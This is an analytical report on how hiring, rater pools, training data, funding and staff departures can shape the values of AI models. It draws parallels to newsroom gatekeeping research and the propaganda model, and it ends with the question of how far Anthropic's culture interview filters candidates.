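# How hiring, rater pools, funding and departures shape the values of AI models

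## What a filter is and how values get into a model

A large language model is a program that has learned to write by training on a great deal of text. People use these models, through chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to draft letters and write code. They also ask them questions that facts can't settle, such as whether a country should cut immigration or whether to put a career ahead of a family. Models differ in how they tend to answer such questions, with one backing a position where another only lists considerations.

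Staff design a model's training, workers grade its answers, and investors and donors pay for it. These people are not a random sample of humanity, and neither are the people who leave. If a model's answers lean one way and nobody at the developer admits to ordering it, an observer has to decide whether the choice of people could have produced the lean. The answers themselves give little evidence of this. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes chatbot text as almost authorless, because a user cannot know who graded the model or what biases those people had.

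### Selection, direction and socialisation

A filter is a step that lets some people, organisations or judgements through more often than others, and so changes the mix of values that gets through. A job interview is a filter, and so is the test a company sets for its raters, the people it pays to write, compare or score model answers for training. Filters change a group's values by selection, which means the values change because of who enters, stays or leaves, without anyone changing their mind. Selection differs from direction, in which someone with authority decides what values a model should have and gets others to carry that out, and from socialisation, in which people take on an organisation's values after they join it.

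The philosopher Elliott Sober used a school class to explain natural selection, an example Luque (2016) retells in *From Toys to Games*. Every child in the class reads at third-grade level because the class admits only children who do. This is selection, because the children read just as well before they came. Each child has a history (Sam's father helped him with his first reading), but nobody needs those histories to explain why the whole class reads at that level. If the class instead took all comers and the weaker readers caught up by imitating the stronger ones, that would be socialisation. If the head told the teachers to drill everyone up to the standard, it would be direction. A visitor who heard the class read would hear the same thing in all three cases. To tell them apart, the visitor would need to know who applied, who got in and how well they read on the first day.

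Direction can also work through a filter, which makes the two easy to confuse. The philosopher Robert Nozick counted filtering among invisible-hand processes, which produce patterns that look designed although nobody aimed at them. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994), he uses recruitment as an example. Powerful people hire from the schools and social circles they know, partly because colleagues with similar values and tastes are easier to work with, and something like a ruling class might form without anyone intending it. He also named the opposite, a hidden-hand explanation, in which apparently unrelated events turn out to result from someone's design. Nozick adds that a ruling class that arose by accident may later maintain itself on purpose. The same hiring record can therefore fit either explanation, and only evidence about intentions can show which is right.

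A filter can change the values in a group without testing for them. Sober illustrates this with a toy box that has several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above, and holds balls of different sizes and colours. When the box is shaken, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *for* a trait, where having the trait causes survival, from selection *of* a trait, where those that have it do better on average, whether or not the trait is the cause. The toy selects for smallness, and this results in selection of green balls. An AI company that hires for programming skill, or a rating contractor that hires for fluent English, may likewise select people of a particular politics or religion without asking about either, so the lack of a political question on an application form is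 only weak evidence that there is no political filter.

Studies that follow people over time give the best evidence of how much of an organisation's character comes from selection and how much from socialisation. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues surveyed recruits to an English police force in the second week of their training, before they had worked alongside serving officers. The recruits already valued conformity and power more, and independence less, than other Britons their age. Nine months later their values had not shifted further in that direction. The sample was only 39 people, and the differences were small. The same researchers did find signs of socialisation among Polish migrants to Britain, whose home, friends, work and language had all changed at once. An engineer who changes employer within one city resembles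 the police recruits, while one who moves across the world for a job and makes all her friends there is closer to the migrants.

Hiring is also only the second of three filters in a cycle that the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described. As Jackson and Chung (2008) summarise it in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, organisations attract people who resemble their members, then select similar ones from among them, and those who don't fit leave. The first filter acts before an employer sees any applications.

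### What counts as a model's values

In this report, a model's values are the stable patterns in its recommendations, refusals and judgments, so one odd answer is not a value. This definition applies whether or not the model believes or feels anything.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's values using a definition close to this one. It uses 550 questions on 11 topics, drawn from a collection written by people in 75 countries. It keeps questions that call for a judgement ("Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") and leaves out those that ask for a fact. The model under test answered each question five times. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of those three probabilities across all the questions on it. Two of the researchers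 checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. The method captures stances but misses other things, such as which requests a model refuses. It is especially useful because it produces numbers that can be compared before and after a change in training.

### The routes from people to a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. People decide which sites and languages to include in that text and which pages to discard as poor. Each of those decisions filters the judgements the model learns from, even though the writers of the pages have no contact with the company.

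Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model answers and behaves. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to a set of prompts, so whoever wrote those answers directly influences the model. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama model, made by Meta, on two popular collections. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, raised the model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, barely changed neutrality and raised support for immigration by 0.15. The researchers suspect that the neutrality came from the OpenAI model's cautious answers in WildChat. If so, a developer who chose WildChat for its realistic prompts would also have trained its model to copy another company's caution.

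Next come the ratings. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide this stage into three steps: people assess the model's answers, the developer trains a reward model on the assessments, and the main model then learns to write answers that score well. A reward model is a model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

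P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are two answers to it. A ≻ B means that a rater picks A over B, and P is the probability of that. The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

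The formula has no term for the rater. If 70% of a pool prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 in A's favour. If only 30% of another pool prefer A, the gap for the same two answers is 0.85 the other way. The main model is then trained to maximise a score that depends on who was in the pool. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the method's known weaknesses. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used shortcut, drops the separate reward model but keeps the same formula, so the composition of the pool matters there too.

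Values can also enter through the reward model, because developers build it from an existing language model and some of that model's leanings survive. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Google's Gemma, by having them score a vocabulary of possible one-word replies to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across the ten, words about relationships took an average of five of the top ten places in the Gemma group, and words about individual achievement and liberty took none. In the Llama group, relationship words averaged 3.67 places and achievement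 and liberty words 2.33. The same difference appeared in the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the finding means that even a company with a balanced pool of raters can inherit a lean from whoever assembled its base model's pretraining text.

The main model also retains tendencies from before this training, because the ratings adjust the probabilities it already gave to answers. In the idealised mathematics that Christian and colleagues set out, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight on that score.

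How far raters shift a model's values depends on the answers they choose between. When Bhatia and colleagues applied three preference-training methods to a standard set of comparisons, most stances on abortion, immigration and climate change moved by about 0.1 or less, although support for climate action rose by 0.27 under one method. They think most stances moved little because the preferred and rejected answers in such sets usually express nearly the same values. The same kind of training did reshape the model when they used pairs built to differ in values. A skewed pool of raters can therefore do little to shift a model's values if the answers in each pair differ only in tone and layout.

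*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a mix of opinions in the training data is enough to shift a model's opinions when nobody instructs it to change them. The researchers took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, including 200 for political party, and built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They trained three models on these sets, using five sequences of training methods. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. On other questions, the models leaned the same way, though less. The amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary tasks, but largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The mix of opinions in the data therefore affects a model's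 answers, but the size of the effect depends on the training method, and a 60% majority in the data will not necessarily become a 60% majority in the answers.

Written rules are the most visible way values get into a model. Several developers publish a constitution, a statement of how their model should behave, and use it in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It lists five named people, "several Claude models" and "many other contributors" as authors. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI uses it internally for training, evaluation and governance. These documents direct a model's values openly, but selection still plays a part because hiring and departures determine who drafts them,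 and a handful of authors can shift a document far more than the same number of raters can shift a pool of thousands.

Models are increasingly used to apply rules. In AI feedback, a model produces ratings in place of people, usually by following written rules. Earlier human raters can still influence those ratings. When OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to its Spec, so that it could compare the rankings with those of members of the public, it acknowledged that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Less obviously, Liu and colleagues found that a model can pass on its leanings through training material that contains no opinions. They had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 school mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on those answers alone. On survey questions, the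 smaller models leaned towards the side of the model whose answers they had been trained on.

### Filters in series

A single mild filter changes a group only a little, but several in a row can turn a minority into a majority.

Let a be the pass rate of people who hold some view, meaning the share of them who get through a filter, and b the pass rate of everyone else. If a share p of N people hold the view, then N·p·a holders get through and N·(1 − p)·b others. Divide the first by the second and N drops out. What remains is the odds, the number of holders for each non-holder:

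odds after = odds before × (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × (a₃/b₃)

with one ratio for each filter. Suppose that 30% of applicants to a company hold a view, and that each of three filters favours them by 1.5 to 1, letting through 60% of holders and 40% of others.

| Stage | Hold the view | Do not | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After the first screening | 180 | 280 | 39% |
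| After interviews | 108 | 112 | 49% |
| Still there some years later | 65 | 45 | 59% |

In odds, 0.43 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.45, which converts to a share of 1.45 ÷ 2.45, or 59%. Only the ratio between the pass rates affects the shares, so pass rates of 6% and 4% would leave far fewer people but the same shares. For departures, the pass rate is the share who stay.

If the same three filters acted on a pool of raters who always picked the answer that suited their view, the Bradley–Terry gap for a contested pair would go from 0.85 against the view to 0.37 in its favour. The reward model would now score the answer that fits the view higher, even though no rater had changed their mind. Taking a majority vote on each pair would make the reversal larger.

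Multiplying the ratios assumes that the filters are independent, meaning that a holder's chances at the second don't depend on having passed the first. Filters are often not independent. If the screening and the interview both favour graduates of the same few universities, and the view is merely common among those graduates, most people who reach the interview already have the degree, so the interview's ratio falls towards 1 and adds little. Multiplying also assumes that views stay fixed. Where socialisation is strong, people who arrived without the view acquire it, and the result wrongly includes this change in the effect of the filters.

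Multiplying the ratios also requires that the same people go through every filter, as they do with hiring and later departures. The ratios for staff and raters can't be multiplied together, because these are separate groups whose influences combine only in the model.

In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) rebuilt a much-cited simulation in which a slight bias against women in performance ratings compounds over successive promotions into a large gap at the top of a firm. They found that the bias did compound, but only over decades of typical promotion cycles, and only when the bias was constant and departures were rare and random. The gap shrank when departures depended more on performance. A five-year-old AI company has not had decades of promotions, so a claim that small biases have accumulated inside one needs either larger ratios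 or more filters.

The formula also applies when nobody fails a filter. Luque objects to Sober's toy on the grounds that selection doesn't require such failures. If a few pairs of birds live on a rich island and one pair breeds faster, its traits will spread even though no bird dies early. Similarly, if raters who hold a view each complete three times as many comparisons as the others, the odds of that view among the ratings are three times the odds among the raters, even though the company turned no one away.

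### The order of work

Anyone who suspects that a filter has acted on a particular model can take the following steps in order. A clear negative at any of the first four rules out that suspicion and makes the remaining steps unnecessary.

1. Describe the filter. Say what it lets through, at which step, and what it selects for. "The company is full of people like that" describes a composition, and the composition may have other causes.
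2. Measure who passes. This takes pass rates for each group, or at least the make-up of the group before and after. A lopsided staff proves nothing about hiring if the applicants were equally lopsided.
3. Trace the route into training. The people in question must have chosen text, written or rated answers, drafted rules, or shaped a model that now gives the feedback. A skewed sales department that touches none of these is a poor suspect.
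4. Test the model on many questions that call for judgement, and see whether it leans the way the filter would push it.
5. Rule out other causes. The same lean could come from the base model, from another company's outputs in the training data, or from an instruction that somebody did give.

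## How newsrooms are filtered without orders

Press researchers encountered this problem long before language models existed. Newspapers have a slant, yet reporters say that nobody tells them what to write, and both can be true. Some researchers looked for the explanation in which stories reach editors, others in who works in the newsroom, and others in which newspapers stay in business.

### What gets past the editor

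For a week in February 1949, an editor at a morning newspaper in the American Midwest kept every story he would normally have thrown away. He chose the paper's national and international news from the copy that three press agencies sent. Each night, after finishing his pages, he wrote on each rejected story why he had turned it down. The journalism researcher David Manning White, who called the editor Mr. Gates, published the results in 1950. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964) reprints them with a note on later work.

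Mr. Gates used about a tenth of what he received. White concluded that his choices were highly subjective, and some of the notes support this, such as "He's too Red". But White's table lists 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories, and about two-thirds are practical: there was no room, a later version was on its way, or the event was too far off. In about 3%, the ones that look most like prejudice, Mr. Gates called a story propaganda or wrote that he would never use it. That figure may understate his prejudices, since an editor who dislikes a story will more easily decide that he has no room for it.

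The amounts he used are better evidence than the reasons he gave. White measured the copy in column inches, so it is possible to work out a pass rate for each kind of news:

| Kind of news | Inches received | Inches used | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interest | 4,171 | 301 | 7% |
| Crime | 527 | 41 | 8% |
| National politics | 1,722 | 205 | 12% |
| Farming | 301 | 78 | 26% |
| Science | 205 | 63 | 31% |
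| All 13 categories | 11,910 | 1,297 | 11% |

Mr. Gates told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but he used a smaller share of them than of any other category. They still filled more of his pages than anything else because they made up 35% of what the agencies sent. Duplication probably explains part of the low rate, since he needed only one version of a story that three agencies had covered. Even so, anyone relying on his own account or on the finished pages would have misjudged how he selected stories.

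He also admitted to a prejudice against the Catholic Church, yet on one of the days White examined, he gave about half of his human interest space to the trial of a Catholic cardinal in Hungary. The agencies were sending many reports on the trial, and newspapers across the country were giving it prominence. His prejudice may have mattered more with smaller items. Three times he rejected a statement in which an American cardinal criticised the agencies' reporting of the trial, twice calling the statement propaganda.

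In 1956, Walter Gieber studied 16 Wisconsin editors who chose which news agency stories to print. He found that they were passive and did not examine the stories in a truly critical way, and he found the same among editors in Indiana. The person who makes the final choice may therefore matter less than whoever supplies the options.

### How reporters learn a policy nobody states

Mr. Gates said he also preferred stories "slanted to conform to our editorial policies", which raises the question of how he knew what the policies were. According to *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001), White examined one editor's personal reasons, while the sociologist Warren Breed looked at how whole news organisations socialise their reporters. Breed's *Social Control in the Newsroom* (1955) draws on interviews with a non-random sample of about 120 newspapermen, mostly in the north-eastern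 United States, at papers selling between 10,000 and 100,000 copies a day.

Breed used "policy" to mean a paper's consistent slant on certain subjects, chiefly politics, business and labour. Papers rarely lied to maintain it, but they left things out or put them on an inside page. The publisher set the policy but could not openly order anyone to follow it, because journalists' ethics forbade slanting the news. New reporters therefore never heard it stated, and told Breed they learned it "by osmosis".

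In his examples, reporters copied what they read in their own paper and noticed what the editor crossed out. One reporter was following a union's preparations for a strike until his boss "said something about it", after which the paper covered the story less. Another wrote a series on resort hotels that discriminated against Jews, but the boss disliked it and it never appeared. A third heard his publisher respond to the 1948 election results with alarm at the prospect of "a labor government".

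Breed's account shows direction at the top and socialisation below it, with little sign of selection. Dismissals were rare. One editor had fired two men in 12 years, and another could remember four dismissals in 15. Breed thought reporters conformed mainly because they respected the editors who had trained them and felt indebted to them. They also wanted promotion, enjoyed the work and cared more about getting the news than about whether it was objective. Neither their union nor any group of colleagues organised against policy. At the few papers where reporters did not respect their superiors, they were apathetic about policy and sometimes hostile to it.

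Breed found one clear filter. An editor who could not avoid a sensitive story could give it to a "safe" reporter, which changed who wrote the story without changing who worked at the paper. Reporters could get around policy by choosing whom to interview and what to quote. Some leaked a story to a friend at another paper, then told their own editor it was too big to ignore. One man regularly wrote about race relations on his own initiative, and his boss printed the articles despite disagreeing with them.

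Selection may explain more of Breed's figures on opinions than he allowed. Of 72 reporters and other staff below executive level, 42 were more liberal than their paper's policy, 27 held similar views and 3 were more conservative. Among the 46 who were under 35, 34 (74%) were more liberal than the policy, compared with 8 of the 26 older staff (31%). Breed says the older men had apparently "mellowed", which would be socialisation. The same gap would appear if many of the dissenters had left by 35, and Breed mentions that a confirmed dissenter could quit the business. Or the generations may have differed from the start, since nearly all the younger newsmen had been to college and only half of the older ones had. Telling these explanations apart requires surveying the same people repeatedly, as Bardi and colleagues did with police recruits, rather than interviewing them once.

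### Which newspapers survive

Breed did not ask where a publisher's policy came from. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky tried to explain why so many large news companies had similar policies. In their "propaganda model", news has to pass through five filters before it reaches the public.

The first filter is ownership. In 1837, a profitable national weekly in Britain cost less than £1,000 to set up. By 1867, a London daily cost about £50,000, and the *Sunday Express*, launched in 1918, spent more than £2 million before it broke even. As costs rose, only the rich could own a newspaper with a large readership. By the 1980s, 24 companies made up the top tier of the American media, with median assets of $2.6 billion.

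The second filter, advertising, determines which papers can afford to continue. The *Daily Herald*, a left-wing British daily, had 4.7 million readers in its last year, almost twice as many as *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* put together. It had 8.1% of national daily circulation but 3.5% of the advertising revenue, because its readers were mostly working class and had less to spend. This works like Sober's toy box. Advertisers selected for readers with money, and the result was selection of papers that those readers liked. No advertiser had to object to the *Herald*'s politics for this to happen, though some advertisers did object to content. In 1985 the conglomerate Gulf + Western withdrew its funding from a New York public television station after the station showed a documentary critical of multinational companies.

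The third filter is sourcing. A newsroom needs a steady supply of stories that it can print without much checking, and governments and large companies can provide one. Herman and Chomsky calculated that the US Air Force put out 150 times as many news releases as two religious organisations that regularly challenged the Pentagon. The fourth filter, flak, is punishment after a story runs, such as lawsuits and threats to withdraw advertising or a broadcasting licence. The fifth is a dominant ideology, which in 1988 meant anticommunism. Herman later added faith in markets.

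These filters act mostly on stories and whole newspapers, unlike Breed's publishers, and they can work even if every journalist is honest. Herman and Chomsky say that news people often work with "complete integrity and goodwill". Their evidence comes from pairs of similar events, such as the killing of a priest by Poland's communist government in 1984 and the killing of four American Catholic missionaries by the national guard of El Salvador, a US ally, in 1980. The American press was far more sympathetic to the victims of enemy governments. However, Herman and Chomsky picked the pairs themselves, and two killings in different countries always differ in more than the politics of the killers.

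### Who gets the job

In February 1996 the British journalist Andrew Marr interviewed Chomsky for the BBC and asked how Chomsky could know that Marr was censoring himself. Chomsky said he was sure Marr believed everything he was saying, but "if you believe something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting" (*Noam Chomsky on Propaganda*, transcript by the blogger scratchindog, 2015).

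Chomsky described a filter that starts in kindergarten and selects people for obedience. He said it works well, though not perfectly. His example was a graduate school reference that says, in coded language, that the applicant doesn't get along with his colleagues. If he was right, a journalist's sincerity is no evidence against a filter. An engineer may also be right that nobody at her company ever told her what to think, and the filter may still have acted before she arrived.

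Marr's sincerity isn't evidence for a filter either. Chomsky's reply is about a journalist with other beliefs who never got the post, and Marr would have sounded just as sincere if no such person existed. To test this, we would need to know what the unsuccessful candidates believed. Breed's figures count against a strong version of the claim, since most of the reporters he studied held different beliefs from their publisher and had the job anyway. A weaker version, limited to senior posts, fits better, because the younger staff all wanted to advance and agreed that opposing policy was a serious obstacle to advancement.

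Benjamin Schneider's cycle of attraction, selection and attrition is a similar idea that does not rely on a theory of power. In his 1987 article *The People Make the Place*, the cycle begins with the founder, whose goals determine what the organisation does and so what kind of person wants to work there. The staff may eventually grow so alike that the organisation cannot adapt when its surroundings change.

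Later tests support parts of the account. Schneider and three colleagues (1998) studied about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers tended to resemble others in their own organisation in personality. The theory predicts this, but socialisation could also produce it, and the study measured personality, not political or moral values. Susan Jackson and colleagues (1991) tested attrition more directly in 93 top management teams at banking companies, and found that teams whose members had more varied backgrounds lost members at a higher rate. Neither study shows how quickly a young company's staff would become alike in their values.

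### Objections to the propaganda model

Many critics called the propaganda model a conspiracy theory that mistakes an outcome for an intention. Herman answered them in his 1996 Monthly Review essay, *The Propaganda Model Revisited*. He said the filters work mainly through the independent actions of many people and firms, and he called intent "an unmeasurable red herring". Some journalists believe what they print and others may know it is false, but he thought that nobody can tell which and that it doesn't matter.

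The first half of this answer is sound, because a pattern in the news does not require a plan. The second half is too quick to dismiss intent. Anyone who wants to change coverage, rather than only predict it, needs to know the intent behind it, because wider recruitment won't help much if the owner is giving orders. Intent can also be measured, and Breed learned a good deal about what publishers wanted by asking the people who worked for them.

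Daniel Hallin, a communications scholar, objected that the model leaves out journalists' professionalism, which he thought central to how the media work. Herman replied that owners had encouraged professionalism because it made newspapers look impartial, and that its rules favour official sources. He pointed out that about 700 journalists covered El Salvador's 1982 election, many of them reportedly sceptical, and the US administration still got the favourable coverage it wanted. Breed's interviews support both men to some extent. Everyone he interviewed said that reporters were free to propose their own stories but seldom did.

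The charge that nobody could prove the model wrong is harder to answer. Marr raised the Watergate scandal, in which the press helped bring down a president. Chomsky replied that Richard Nixon had attacked the Democratic Party, which was powerful enough to defend itself. He contrasted this with COINTELPRO, a much larger FBI programme against left-wing and Black movements, which came to light at about the same time and got far less attention. The comparison is reasonable, but the model allows for open debate whenever powerful people disagree, and one can nearly always find some disagreement afterwards. Even the model's unpopularity can be counted in its favour, because Herman and Chomsky predicted that scholars would neglect and scorn it, as Pedro-Carañana, Broudy and Klaehn (2018) note in their introduction to *The Propaganda Model Today*.

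Herman answered the related charge of determinism by saying that any model has deterministic elements, and that critics should show where the model's predictions fail or offer a better model. He also wrote in Monthly Review that the model may be "entirely inapplicable in some cases". It would be easier to test if someone first recorded whether political and business leaders agreed on an issue, and only then looked at how the press covered it. Likewise, anyone who suspects that a filter shapes an AI model should write down which way it would push the model, and on which questions, before testing the model.

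### Owners or readers

If ownership is a filter, we might expect papers with different owners to lean differently. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant*, tested this on 433 American dailies, which together had 74% of the country's daily circulation. They used speeches in Congress in 2005 to pick out 1,000 phrases that helped distinguish the parties. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted these phrases in each paper's news coverage and scored the paper by which party's language it resembled.

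The politics of a paper's potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Papers with the same owner had somewhat similar slants, but mainly because owners tend to buy papers in the same part of the country. Owners' political donations did not predict slant. To check that papers were following their readers and not the reverse, the two economists used local church attendance, which goes with voting Republican but which newspapers are unlikely to affect, and the relationship held.

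The economists also considered whether reporters' own politics could explain the slant, and thought it unlikely because of the cost. They estimated that a paper would raise its variable profits by 18% if it matched its readers' slant instead of its staff's. Editors' and reporters' salaries come to roughly 10% of those profits, so letting reporters write as they pleased would be more profitable only if staff willing to write what readers wanted cost at least 180% more than local staff. The economists suggest that papers may match their readers partly through their choice of editorial staff. If so, readers' preferences shape who gets hired, and an observer who saw only the lopsided staff would wrongly attribute the slant to the staff's own politics.

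Gentzkow and Shapiro's study is good evidence against the simple idea that newspapers lean the way their owners vote, but much weaker evidence against Herman and Chomsky's claim. The study compared newspapers with one another, so it would not detect a slant that all of them share. Comparing AI models only with one another has the same limitation. The study's scale also runs from congressional Democrats to congressional Republicans, and Chomsky's complaint is that both parties sit within a narrow range. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that owners may still influence coverage of subjects they particularly care about, and cite research showing that papers whose parent companies stood to gain from a 1996 telecommunications law covered it more favourably.

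A change of owner is a sharper test of an owner's influence than a comparison of different papers. In *Local News and National Politics*, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain (2019) studied local television stations that Sinclair, a large broadcasting company with a conservative reputation, bought in 2017. They used transcripts from 743 stations to compare changes in coverage at the stations Sinclair bought with changes at other stations in the same markets. After the purchase, national politics' share of coverage rose by about three percentage points, an increase of roughly a quarter, while local politics' share fell. Coverage also moved to the right, and the audience shrank slightly. If viewers had wanted the change, the audience should have grown, so the new owner is the likelier cause.

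Both studies could be right, because most owners may leave slant to the market while a few do not, and an average across all owners would hide those few. But the Sinclair result is not clear evidence of a filter, because the company also directs its stations' coverage by sending them segments they have to broadcast. To show that selection also played a part, researchers would have to find out who left the stations after the sale and who replaced them.

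### Counterparts at an AI developer

Each newsroom mechanism has a rough counterpart at a company that trains models. The table lists an observation that would count as evidence for each counterpart and one that would count against it.

| In the newsroom | At an AI developer | Would confirm it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor chooses from agency copy | Staff choose which text, prompts and answers to train on | Material with one viewpoint has a higher pass rate | Pass rates are equal, and only the supply is lopsided |
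| Reporters learn an unstated policy | New staff learn which proposals managers approve | The same people's views move towards the company's after they join | Their views were the same on their first day |
| People with other beliefs don't get the job | Screening of applicants, including values interviews | Holders of a view get fewer offers than equally qualified applicants | Applicants and recruits hold the view equally often |
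| Dissenters quit | Staff leave over the company's choices | People who left already differed from those who stayed | Both groups held the same mix of views |
| Ownership | Founders and controlling investors | Answers shift after control changes, and rivals' answers do not | Rivals' answers shift in the same way |
| Advertisers and readers | Paying customers | The lean differs between products in line with their customers' views | The lean is the same whoever the customers are |
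| Sourcing | A few suppliers of text, ratings and base models | The lean changes when the developer changes supplier | The lean survives the change |
| Flak | Lawsuits, press campaigns or government retaliation | Answers change on the disputed subject soon after the attack | Answers had changed already, or change equally on every subject |
| Ideology | Assumptions that all the developers share | Models from rival companies differ from the public in the same direction | Rival models differ from the public in different directions |

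An observation that confirms a mechanism may be consistent with direct orders as well as with selection. This is especially true of the ownership row, since an owner can tell staff to change the model, as Elon Musk has done with Grok.

The comparison with newsrooms fails in some respects. Breed's publishers kept their policies unwritten because journalists' ethics forbade such policies, whereas AI developers write many of their rules down and some publish them. If a model refuses a request that its published rules require it to refuse, the rules can explain the refusal without a filter. A filter could still operate on questions where the rules are silent or vague, and in the choice of people who wrote them.

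Staff at AI developers are also further from the product than reporters are. A reporter's opinion can be in print the next morning, in a story he wrote. Hardly anyone at an AI developer writes the answers that users read, so an employee's opinion reaches them only indirectly. Lopsided opinion among staff is therefore stronger evidence of a slant in a newspaper than in an AI model.

A model is much easier to test than a newspaper. A newspaper covers an event once, so Herman and Chomsky had to compare pairs of events that only partly matched. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one name or word, and ask an older version too if the developer still offers it. White couldn't repeat Mr. Gates's week with a different editor, but a developer can train the same small model twice, with ratings from two different pools of people, and compare the answers.

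## Checking the hiring filter

To find out whether its staff differ from other people because of who applied, whom it accepted or who changed after joining, an AI developer would have to put the same questions to applicants, to new recruits, and to the same recruits a year or two later. Developers don't normally publish anything like this, but some invented figures show why it matters. Suppose that 20% of software engineers hold some view:

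| Group | Share who hold the view | Odds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers in general | 20% | 0.25 | |
| Applicants | 40% | 0.67 | × 2.7 |
| New recruits | 50% | 1.00 | × 1.5 |
| The same recruits two years later | 60% | 1.50 | × 1.5 |

The odds rise sixfold in all, and the biggest rise comes before anyone at the company reads an application. Even with neutral interviews, the final share would have been 50%, so an observer who saw only the top and bottom rows might well give the interviewers too much of the blame. The bottom row has to include recruits who have since left, or departures will be mistaken for changes of mind.

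A company that hires machine learning researchers will end up with a staff unlike the general public even if it ignores applicants' opinions, so the fair comparison is with people who could have done the job.

### Who applies to Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful case because journalists have described its hiring in some detail. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has come to rank AI among the most neglected risks. This is the attraction stage of Schneider's cycle, and it probably shaped the company's early character more than any interview did.

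The applicants have probably changed since then. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, though its value later slipped towards $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) put its staff at more than 2,500 in August, and Nolan gives a figure of more than 5,000 for November. The August figure may have been out of date, but if both are roughly right, about half of the staff joined within a few months, when a job there could make someone rich.

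Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Judgment is harder to score than a programming test, so managers have more room to prefer candidates who think as they do. Hiring could therefore select more strongly on values than it used to, even if nobody intends it.

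### The culture interview

Every candidate for a job at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated to conduct it, according to Axios's *Scoop*, published in August 2026. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions differ because the company suggests them but doesn't fully script them. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. According to one of Axios's sources, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

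The question about stock apparently selects for willingness to lose money for the sake of safety, but the standard for passing is not public. The best clue is a post on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, by someone who told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they wrote. This is one person's impression of an interviewer's reaction, and it doesn't show whether an honest but lukewarm answer leads to rejection.

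Sober's distinction between selection for a trait and selection of a trait applies here. The people who can stay calm at the thought of their shares becoming worthless include those who care deeply about safety, but also those who are already rich or good at telling interviewers what they want to hear. According to Axios, Bloomberg has reported that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. The founder of one coaching firm told Bloomberg that the coaching is worth the money if it adds $200,000 to a salary. If candidates also rehearse for the culture interview, those who care most about the salary have the most reason to do so.

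Coaching of this kind could make the filter almost useless. Suppose half of the applicants really would accept a loss for safety, and interviewers pass 80% of them and 40% of the others. Two-thirds of those who pass are then sincere. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 70%, the sincere share falls to 53%, barely above the 50% expected with no interview.

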